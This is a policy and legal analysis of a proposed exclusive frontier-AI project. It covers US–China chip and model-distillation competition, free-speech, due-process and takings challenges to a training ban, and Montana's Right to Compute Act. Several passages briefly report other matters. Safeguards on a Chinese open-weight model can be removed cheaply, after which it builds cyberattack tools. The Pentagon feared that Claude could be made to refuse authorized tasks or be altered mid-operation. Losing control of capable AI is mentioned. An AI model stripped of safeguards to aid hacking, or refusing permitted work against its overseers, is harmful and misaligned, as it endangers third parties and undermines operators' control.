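Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that Chinese developers have relied on American technology: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in data centers just outside it, and the outputs of the best American models, which they use to train their own.

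Since 2023 the United States has required a license to sell advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China. The Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that this covers their subsidiaries anywhere in the world, as explained in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But the export rules left a gap, because a Chinese lab could still rent time on chips that someone else owned. In November 2026 the department issued a rule on this kind of remote access. Parekh describes the rule as part of a push by Washington and the American labs to cut off all three inputs at once.

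If the push works, the gap should grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Chinese labs also have less money to work around the shortage. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

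There are good reasons to doubt that the controls will hold. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion, though Nvidia's chief executive testified that the company had broken no trade laws. The US government has also changed its policy often. In January 2026 it loosened the rules to allow case-by-case licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026), and ten months later it restricted rentals.

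The copying of American models is another problem for the industry's argument. In a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American frontier models. The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted this way. They were arguing for tougher policy and may overstate this dependence. But if they are even partly right, American companies speed up their Chinese competitors whenever they start selling a better model. An exclusive project that kept its strongest models off the market would cut off that help, so restricting American firms could slow Chinese ones too.

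### American companies that use Chinese models

Many American businesses have already chosen Chinese open-weight models over American ones. The committees' report, published on November 20, 2026, examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

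IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each, and estimated that replacing one of the models would take six months. Both companies had downloaded the weights and paid Chinese developers nothing. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

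The two committee chairmen said that no American developer offered the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. Eleven days after their report, Amazon released the weights of a new model, Ergo. By Raschka's measure, it is the best American open-weight model, but it is 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

This is awkward for an industry that presents itself as America's defense against Chinese AI, and supporters of an exclusive project would surely bring it up. But it also gives open-source users their best argument against such a project. A ban on new American open-weight models above some size would not stop Airbnb from downloading the next version of Qwen. China could then win much of the market for AI that businesses run themselves, even if the project's models remained much more capable.

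The government could ban Chinese models as well, but the ban would be hard to enforce. Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American phone networks, and inspectors could at least find that equipment. Models would be harder to find because anyone can copy one, rename it and build it into another product.

### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

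The strength of this argument depends on which danger the project is supposed to prevent. If the main danger is losing control of a highly capable AI, it matters much less which country builds it, and rushing to beat China makes losing control more likely. If the main danger is that a government will use AI to dominate its citizens or neighbors, it matters a great deal which country leads. Anthropic warns of "automated repression at scale" if authoritarian states have the best models.

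On misuse by criminals, recent evidence supports the industry's argument. In spring 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Users can remove that model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. American restraint had given software companies about five months to fix their weaknesses. That time was useful, but a domestic ban that delayed such dangers by only a few months would be hard to justify if it meant losing the whole private frontier industry.

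Making this argument can also help make it true. The more American companies describe AI as a weapon that must stay out of Chinese hands, the more reason Beijing has to see their labs as part of a military program and speed up its own. The Cairo Review's analysis criticizes Anthropic for treating the need for strong safety rules and the need for a decisive lead over China as one claim.

### Why membership matters

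China shows no sign of stopping by itself. Its State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds help the leading developers bear heavy losses, according to the House committees. Beijing does control its labs closely through model registration, data rules, cybersecurity reviews and the allocation of computing power. It has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But these controls mostly govern how companies use and share their models, and don't stop a lab from training a more capable model.

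The industry's argument would fail if China either joined the project or accepted the same limit on training outside it, and if inspectors could verify everyone's compliance. Lehane himself has moved partway toward this idea. The Cairo Review reports that he has since suggested using America's lead to build a global governance body, possibly including China, and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs. A dialogue on frontier models was also under discussion at the US-China summit in May 2026, though the review predicts major political obstacles.

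Beijing could probably enforce a limit on its companies more easily than Washington could on American ones. A secret program run by the Chinese state would be a bigger worry than companies disobeying. Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding such a program while frontier training still takes tens of thousands of chips, but that chance would fall each year as better training methods reduce the number needed. Excluded firms would then argue that China is cheating, rather than that it won't stop, and nobody could prove them wrong without access to Chinese data centers.

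China would remain outside a Western alliance and keep training its own models. Excluded firms could then argue, with some evidence, that several labs do better than one. By Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, where several private labs compete. These labs try different methods, and a failed training run at one doesn't delay the others. The firms could also point to China's own behavior. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has good reason not to nationalize its leading labs, because a state-run lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to computing power.

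Supporters can reply that competing labs split their resources and repeat much of each other's work. As of May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A single project with priority access to those clusters could train a larger model than any one company can, and would have fewer sites to guard against spies. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI (2025) listed the resources behind America's lead as "chips, data, talent and energy". Governments could direct chips and energy to the project, but they couldn't stop researchers from quitting.

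Nobody has tried either approach at this scale, so the dispute is hard to settle in advance. The changeover looks like the most dangerous period for an alliance, because moving staff, chips and data centers into a new international organization could easily take a year, which is longer than the American lead. Belfield's proposed partnership would reduce that risk by starting as a pilot while the private labs kept working. Excluded firms would have their strongest argument if a ban took effect before the project was ready to train models.

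## Free-speech and due-process challenges to a ban or license

If political resistance failed, American firms shut out of frontier training would probably sue. They could argue that the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, that the agency enforcing it lacked authority, or that the government had denied them a fair hearing. All three arguments would be stronger against a rule that an agency or the president made alone than against an act of Congress.

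### What courts treat as speech

A project could restrict published research, source code, training runs, the release of model weights, or model-generated text. Research papers are clearly speech. The nearest precedents for the rest are three cases about computer programs.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an export license to publish it. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, 2 to 1. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to each other. It struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, a government restriction that stops speech before it happens. Officials could refuse a license for almost any reason, they faced no firm deadline, and no court could review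 a refusal.

*Bernstein* is less useful to AI companies than its fame suggests, because the panel's opinion binds no court. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion later in 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place, and a district judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003. Lawyers can still cite the opinion's reasoning.

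*Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code, and it is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The government let him export a printed book chapter containing code, but required a license for the electronic version. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It added that judges should consider what a program can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The export rules had changed by then, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were valid.

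In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down. Because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, regardless of what the code might teach a reader, the court applied intermediate scrutiny, which allows restrictions that serve a substantial government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

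These cases protect explaining and sharing code much more than running it. Training is mostly running code, so a limit on training looks more like a limit on operating a machine than a limit on publishing.

### Are model weights speech?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training but not the weights. Engineers write, discuss and teach the algorithms in readable text. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and the weights instruct a machine rather than a person. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, and say that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*. That overstates the ruling, because the panel expressed no opinion on object code, which Bernstein's case didn't involve. In *Corley*, a magazine had posted the program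 DeCSS as both source and object code, and the court treated the program as speech.

One argument for protecting weights is that some researchers study them directly to find out how models work, which may be enough if a work needs only a few people who can read it. Another is that a developer that posts weights is publishing information, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court described creating and disseminating information as speech. Users have a claim too, because the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. Mark and Scher accept that it probably protects text that people use a model to write. They also acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is itself expressive, so a court couldn't regulate the function without also regulating the expression.

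Companies could extend this argument to training. The Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink in 1983, and said in 2011 that a rule against creating speech is no different from a rule against distributing it. On this reasoning, a ban on building the best language models might burden what people would have written with them.

A court could well accept the argument for releasing weights, but the argument for training is weaker. A newspaper tax singles out the press, while a compute threshold applies equally to a chatbot and a model of protein folding. Courts are also still unsure about outputs. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. The best speech claims may therefore belong to open-source developers, who publish what they make but have the least money for lawyers.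 (Montana's right-to-compute law links the use of computers to free expression, and xAI has raised a speech claim against a California law on disclosing training data.)

### Licenses, bans and secret research

Even if models are speech, the government can regulate them. Requiring a license to show a film or hold a parade is an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow under certain conditions. Mark and Scher list them: the agency must have clear standards and decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. They think a licensing system for frontier models could meet these conditions.

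A court would review the system more strictly if it regulated content. Safety tests look at what a model writes, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, so a judge might call them content-based and therefore apply strict scrutiny, under which a restriction stands only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher think the government could sometimes satisfy even strict scrutiny. Their main example is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from training designated terrorist organizations in peaceful conflict resolution. A compute threshold avoids most of this problem because it is based on the number of operations in a training run, regardless of what the model will write.

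But Mark and Scher are defending licenses that a company could get. They warn that if the First Amendment protects AI, an outright moratorium would come close to a classic prior restraint, a direct ban on publication that courts presume unconstitutional. A license that only the project can hold is a ban for everyone else. Forethought's draft treaty would let the project approve some outside training, but excluded firms would then be asking a competitor for permission, and they could argue that it has every reason to refuse. Judges also tend to distrust laws that let one speaker do what others may not.

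Classifying research as secret would be much harder to defend. A project might want secrecy because better training methods would let outsiders reach the same abilities below the compute limit. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", the standard from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War.

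Mark and Scher find only one case that tested the secrecy rules for nuclear research against the First Amendment. In 1979 a district judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. The judge knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power. The hacking ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in 2026 gives the government better evidence, but a court might still want proof that a specific paper would cause a specific disaster.

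### Authority from Congress and reasons for the rule

Excluded firms could defeat a ban or license without winning on free speech if the agency had no power to impose it. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject an EPA plan to move power generation away from coal under a little-used section of the Clean Air Act. Closing the frontier AI business to private companies would almost certainly be a major question, and Mark and Scher conclude that even a licensing system would require a new statute.

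A president who wants to act quickly might still try to use an old statute. In 2023 the Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but requiring a report is a much smaller step than forbidding the run. The act has also long let presidents allocate scarce materials for national defense, so denying chips to private labs could be easier to defend than banning training, at least while chips are scarce.

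An agency with clear authority still has to give good reasons for its decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Companies would ask why the limit was 10²⁵ operations and not 10²⁶, and whether audits would have been enough. They could raise the same questions each time the agency lowered the limit. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rulemaking is already too slow for AI, and a series of lawsuits would slow it further.

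### What hearing a company is owed

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process. Courts decide how much process a company is due by weighing its interest, the risk of a mistake, how much further safeguards would reduce that risk, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government.

A lab that already held a training license would be in a stronger position than one applying for its first. A license that the government can withdraw only for good cause is a form of property, and federal law normally requires written notice and a chance to correct the problem before an agency withdraws a license, with exceptions for willful violations and public safety. An applicant has a comparable right only if the statute entitles anyone who meets its conditions to a license. Mark and Scher advise regulators to state exactly when that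 entitlement begins. A project's founders could avoid creating the entitlement by leaving the decision to officials' discretion, but that would weaken their defense if a court decided models were speech.

National security affects what the government must disclose more than whether it must give a hearing. Except in an emergency, an agency that wants to label an organization a security risk must tell it beforehand, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied this rule to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. But the court left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. An excluded firm that won on procedure alone might therefore just be refused again, with a better explanation.

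### Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon

Two suits that Anthropic filed on March 9, 2026 provide the best recent evidence of how judges treat a frontier lab in a national security dispute. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its remaining restrictions on the use of Claude. He said he would otherwise label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without them. Amodei publicly refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal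 designation followed on March 3. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

The Pentagon had used two procurement laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures within 17 days. Her final ruling on August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), decided each claim as follows.

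| Anthropic's claim | Result | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retaliation for protected speech | Won | Officials had tied the punishment to Anthropic's public criticism |
| Denial of due process | Won | The company had no chance to respond beforehand, and there was no emergency |
| No authority for the ban on contractors' dealings | Won | The government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Unlawful and arbitrary designation | Won | The law covers sabotage, not an open dispute over contract terms, and the Pentagon skipped required steps |
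| Unauthorized orders by other agencies | Won in part | Several agencies had taken only interim steps or none |
| President's order exceeded his constitutional powers | Lost | Anthropic hadn't shown that he clearly lacked the power |

The due-process ruling shows how a hearing could have corrected a factual mistake. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin found that the company could easily have cleared up this misunderstanding if anyone had asked. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin found no evidence for that, and noted that the day after the designation, an official had told Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

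The second suit went directly to the D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 they ruled for the government, 2 to 1, finding that Hegseth had broken neither the act nor the Constitution.

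Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorized, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lin had found a similar fear implausible a month earlier. The later ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring Claude from defense work.

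Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would grant the rehearing. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

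Anthropic's First Amendment claim, as Calvert (2026) explains in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, was that the government had punished it for its public position. Neither suit depended on whether Claude is speech. Because the claim was about punishment, the California victory would be of limited help to an excluded firm. Lin had evidence that the president and the defense secretary insulted the company on social media while they punished it, and a more careful government would leave less evidence. The D.C. Circuit's decision may better show how judges would treat a calmly worded order with a security rationale.

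A retaliation claim would fit selective absorption best. If the project hired two labs and passed over a third that had spent heavily on election campaigns against it, the third lab could argue that officials had excluded it for its politics. A few emails in which officials hinted at that motive might be enough to bring the case to trial.

### If Congress passes a general ban

A statute that banned all private training above a set limit would remove most of these claims. The major questions doctrine wouldn't apply if the text was clear. Congress doesn't have to explain its decisions as an agency does, or give each company a hearing before it passes a general law. Retaliation would be very hard to prove, since courts rarely strike down an otherwise valid law because of what some legislators said about it. The Constitution forbids Congress from singling out a company for punishment, but a limit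 that applied to everyone outside the project would probably not count as punishment.

The free-speech claim would remain, and *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) suggests how it might go. Congress had ordered the video app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court assumed that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it unanimously, a week after hearing arguments. It accepted Congress's judgment that China could collect data on 170 million American users. Excluded AI firms would have a somewhat better case than TikTok, because most are American and the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow. But a training run doesn't carry anyone's speech, while TikTok carried that of millions of people. Courts would probably uphold a ban on training if Congress had compiled good evidence of the danger, but they probably would not uphold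 a ban on publishing research.

Companies could still contest how the government applied the statute, including any refusal to grant an exception. If the members of an international project voted to lower the compute limit, American firms could also argue that the old limit applied until Congress or a US agency adopted the new one. They could cite a 2006 D.C. Circuit ruling that decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, were not themselves law that American courts could enforce. Each reduction could then bring more lobbying and another lawsuit.

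## State right-to-compute laws

A state can give people more protection against its own officials than the US Constitution requires. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to do this for computing in general. Its Right to Compute Act makes it harder for state agencies, counties and towns to restrict the use of computers. A developer could use the act against a Montana agency that tried to limit AI training, but the act would be nearly useless against a federal ban, which an exclusive project would need.

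### What the Montana act contains

The main rule in the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any government action that restricts private ownership or use of computational resources "for lawful purposes" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is the strict-scrutiny test from free-speech law.

In the act's findings, the legislature based the right on Montana's constitution, which protects free expression and the right to acquire, possess and protect property. It found that both protections also "embody" a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. If Montana's courts agreed, the right would already be part of the state constitution and the legislature couldn't repeal it. But a legislature's finding about what the constitution means doesn't bind the courts.

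The main rule also describes the restrictions it covers as infringing on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression. A company would argue that this wording describes every restriction on computing. The state could argue that the wording adds a condition, so the company would have to prove an infringement first. That would raise again the question of whether training a model is speech, though the company could rely on property rights instead.

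The definitions are very broad. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and machine learning, so the definition easily covers a training run. Government actions include laws, ordinances, rules, permits and administrative practices that restrict the use of these resources by their owner or "invitees". A lab that rents chips from a cloud company would have to argue that it is an invitee.

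A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. The act gives four examples: making sure AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk management policy, stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and preventing nuisances from data centers. Preventing an AI catastrophe isn't among them, but the list is open-ended.

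The act imposes one duty on users of AI. A company that lets an AI system control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant or water system, must write a reasonable risk management policy. The duty applies only if the system makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", which the act doesn't define. The company can write the policy after it starts using the system, and a plan prepared under federal rules is enough. The act has many exemptions, including one for chatbots whose terms of use forbid generating unlawful content. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) calls the duty "pretty narrow".

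The section of Montana's act headed "Preemption by federal law" provides only that nothing in the act may "be construed to preempt federal laws", which no state law could do anyway. The act's definition of a government entity matters more. It covers only state and local bodies, so a federal agency could restrict computing in Montana without having to meet the act's test.

### How the bill changed

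The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced by Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, required the government to have a compelling interest "in public health or safety" to justify a restriction. The enacted text drops those words and refers only to protecting the public, so the government could now defend a limit on training as a way to protect elections or prevent a dangerous concentration of power. The change makes little difference to a limit meant to prevent mass deaths, which would also have met the original wording.

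Another change helped companies. The original bill required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to switch off the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a fallback plan every year. The legislature replaced both requirements with the risk management policy.

It also removed the word "fee" from the list of government actions. Montana might therefore be able to charge a large fee for frontier training without having to satisfy strict scrutiny, though a court could still treat a prohibitive fee as a restriction.

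### Who promoted the idea

Zolnikov had already written a 2023 law protecting Bitcoin miners, who run many computers to earn cryptocurrency, from special local rules. *Right to compute explained*, by Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, credits the broader act to the work of Tanner Avery and the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank. The Abundance Institute promotes similar laws elsewhere.

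The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, publishes a *Right to Compute Act*, most of which matches Montana's law word for word. The model omits Montana's requirement to write a risk management policy but still lists such a policy as an example of a compelling interest. That example wasn't in Zolnikov's original bill, so ALEC probably copied Montana's final text.

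Promoters of right-to-compute laws opposed limits on training, among other things. Barkley and Chinault object to licensing rules based on compute thresholds, which they say could make it illegal for universities and start-ups to train advanced models without government approval. They accept that SB 1047's thresholds targeted only the largest developers, but argue that the bill would have made it easier to pass limits on smaller ones later. Thierer (2026), in *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392*, told Ohio legislators that a right to compute would help American technology companies compete with China.

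Critics quoted in Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* warn that large corporations could benefit most. Local governments have a more immediate complaint, since the Montana act and most measures modeled on it would make their decisions about AI harder to defend in court.

### Other states

Montana still appears to be the only state with a general right to compute. In the same month, Arizona passed a much narrower law that stops local governments from restricting people's use of computing power at home.

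New Hampshire came closest to joining Montana. Its House passed a bill by voice vote in March 2026, after a committee approved it 15 to 0. The sponsor, Keith Ammon, compared the logic gates in a computer chip to the letters of the alphabet, according to Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*. He argued that the government should need equally strong reasons to restrict how people combine either. The state Senate sent the bill for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). The House had already rejected a separate constitutional amendment in January.

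An Ohio House committee approved an amended right-to-compute bill on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the full House had not passed it by August. The bill borrows heavily from Montana's law and repeats an apparent typing error, citing an international AI standard numbered 4200 instead of 42001.

Other versions made less progress. South Carolina's bill went to a House committee in January 2026 and had stalled by late April, according to LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026). A Virginia committee postponed the state's bill to the next session, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Gizmodo also reported that a bill was under consideration in South Dakota and that one had failed in committee in Idaho.

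There appear to be no lawsuits under the Montana act so far, although disputes over data centers have given companies opportunities to sue. In July 2026 Missoula County stopped new and expanding data centers for up to a year while it rewrote its rules. Fairbanks reports in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* that all 30 members of the public who commented were in favor. A developer could argue that the pause restricts the use of computational resources, but the county could answer that preventing data center nuisances is one of the act's examples of a compelling interest.

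Two other Montana counties went to court over proposed public votes on data centers. Yellowstone County's commissioners asked a judge whether a petition was valid. In Butte-Silver Bow, a judge temporarily stopped the local government from retroactively changing a signature deadline (Drew, 2026, *Citizens group gets temporary reprieve in Butte-Silver Bow data center lawsuit*). Both cases are mainly about local election and zoning powers, so neither is likely to settle what the right to compute means.

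### A ban on training above 10²⁶ FLOP

If a government banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations (the threshold in California's SB 53), the Montana act's usefulness to a developer would depend on which government imposed the ban.

The developer would have its best chance against a Montana agency, and would probably win. An agency can't override a statute, so the agency would have to show that the ban was necessary and narrowly tailored. Preventing mass casualties would surely count as a compelling interest. But the developer could argue that audits or security rules would be enough, and that the ban would also cover harmless models, such as large ones that forecast weather. The agency might reply that nobody can test a model before training it. It would have more trouble explaining how a ban in Montana alone could prevent a catastrophe when the developer could train the same model in Wyoming.

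The result would probably be different if Montana's legislature passed the ban itself. The act's wording covers every branch of state government, and therefore new statutes, but an ordinary statute like this one can't bind later legislatures. When two statutes conflict and a court can't reconcile them, it usually follows the later and more specific one, which here would be the ban. A ban already in force when the act passed would have been easier to challenge because the act would have been the later law.

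The legislature could also remove any doubt by stating that the ban applies despite the Right to Compute Act, or by repealing the act. Either would take only an ordinary majority and the governor's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Montana's next regular session begins in January 2027. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* avoids this conflict by covering state agencies and local governments but expressly excluding the legislature.

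The act would give the developer no claim against a federal statute. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal ban would override the act, and Congress can almost certainly regulate frontier training as interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban even cannabis that patients grew at home for their own use under California law. Congress's power is much clearer over a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars and produces a model for sale across the country.

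Montana has already lost a similar dispute with the federal government. In 2009 it passed a law declaring that federal gun rules didn't apply to guns made and kept in the state. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2013 that federal law preempted the state law.

A federal statute carrying out a treaty would also override state right-to-compute laws. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law protecting migratory birds under a treaty, over Missouri's objection that birds were a matter for the states. If a court doubted that Congress's ordinary powers covered the statute, the government could use the treaty to defend it, though it would hardly need to for a statute on frontier training.

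Some treaties become enforceable in American courts only after Congress passes a law to carry them out. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas didn't have to follow an international court's judgment on the rights of foreign prisoners, even though the president had ordered state courts to comply. If the United States joined an exclusive project under such a treaty and Congress never banned training outside the project, Montana could keep allowing it.

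### Why "lawful purposes" could empty the right

The act protects the use of computers only for lawful purposes. A government that makes large training runs illegal can argue that training above the limit is no longer a lawful purpose, so the act doesn't protect it. Under this reading, the act wouldn't protect any use of computers that a government had made illegal.

A Montana court would probably reject this argument from an agency. A training run's purpose might be to build a chatbot, which is lawful even if the run breaks a rule about its size. Courts also try not to read a law in a way that makes it pointless.

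The argument would be much stronger once Congress had passed a ban. In *Coats v. Dish Network* (2015), Colorado's supreme court considered a state law that barred employers from firing people for "lawful activities" outside work. An employee had lost his job for using medical cannabis, which Colorado allowed but federal law did not. The court ruled that an activity had to be lawful under both state and federal law, so the state law did not protect him.

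Montana's courts wouldn't have to follow Colorado's, but the same reasoning would fit the act well. Suppose a Montana agency refused a permit for a data center because its owner planned to train a model above the federal limit. The owner could challenge the refusal under the act because it came from a state agency. The agency could then cite the federal ban to show that training the model was an unlawful purpose.

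### Why a constitutional amendment is stronger

A right in a state constitution would bind the legislature as well as state agencies. Montana's legislature couldn't remove it with an ordinary bill, because a constitutional amendment needs voters' approval and, if legislators propose it, the support of two-thirds of them.

New Hampshire's failed amendment shows why the wording of these laws would still matter. The text in the New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6 (2025) Detail* (2025) would have protected people's freedom to access and use computing resources, and it did not mention lawful purposes. It also prohibited discriminatory restrictions that "unreasonably burden" the right. A state ban that exempted one favored project would have been an obvious target for a challenge under that clause. But the amendment protected "individuals", so a company might not have been able to use it, and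 it is harder to prove that a burden is unreasonable than that a law fails strict scrutiny.

A House committee opposed the proposed state constitutional amendment 17 to 0, and the full House then rejected it, so it never reached the ballot. There it would have needed approval from two-thirds of those voting on it. Opposition to data centers in Missoula County suggests that voters may be no easier to persuade than legislators. Even a successful amendment would give way to a valid federal ban, because the Supremacy Clause also applies to state constitutions.

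### Refusing to help enforce a federal ban

A state can't cancel a federal ban, but it can refuse to help enforce it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't order local sheriffs to run background checks on gun buyers. Montana could therefore forbid its police, regulators and attorney general to look for illegal training runs or help federal agents investigate them. The Right to Compute Act has no such provision, so the legislature would have to pass one.

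Montana has refused to help enforce federal law before, barring state and local officials in 2021 from enforcing federal bans on certain firearms. Missouri went further that year by declaring some federal gun laws invalid. A federal appeals court struck down Missouri's law in 2024. The court accepted that the state could withhold its help, but not that it could declare federal law void.

Congress could pressure a state that refused, for example by attaching conditions to federal grants. The Supreme Court allows such conditions if, among other requirements, they relate to the purpose of the funding and don't amount to coercion. State officials couldn't obstruct federal inspectors, and a state university would have to obey the training limit like any other developer.

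States' refusal to help enforce federal law has mattered a great deal for cannabis, because federal agents can't police thousands of growers and shops without local help. It would matter much less for frontier AI, because few sites have enough chips for frontier training and federal inspectors could watch those sites on their own. They would need more local help if the project kept lowering the compute limit until it covered small companies and university groups.

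## Claims for compensation under the US Takings Clause

A federal ban on frontier training would override a state right-to-compute law, but it would still have to satisfy the Fifth Amendment. The amendment's Takings Clause lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". An excluded lab could therefore accept that a ban was lawful and still sue for its losses. Its claim would be strong if the government seized its chips, weights or shares, but weak if the government only forbade it to train.

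### Seizing chips, weights or shares

When the government takes possession of property, it almost always has to pay, however good its reasons. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers challenged a program that made them hand over part of their crop, 47% one year and 30% the next, to keep prices up. The Supreme Court ruled that the clause protects raisins as fully as land. A project that took a lab's chips would owe the lab their market value, which is fairly easy to establish because companies buy and sell chips every day.

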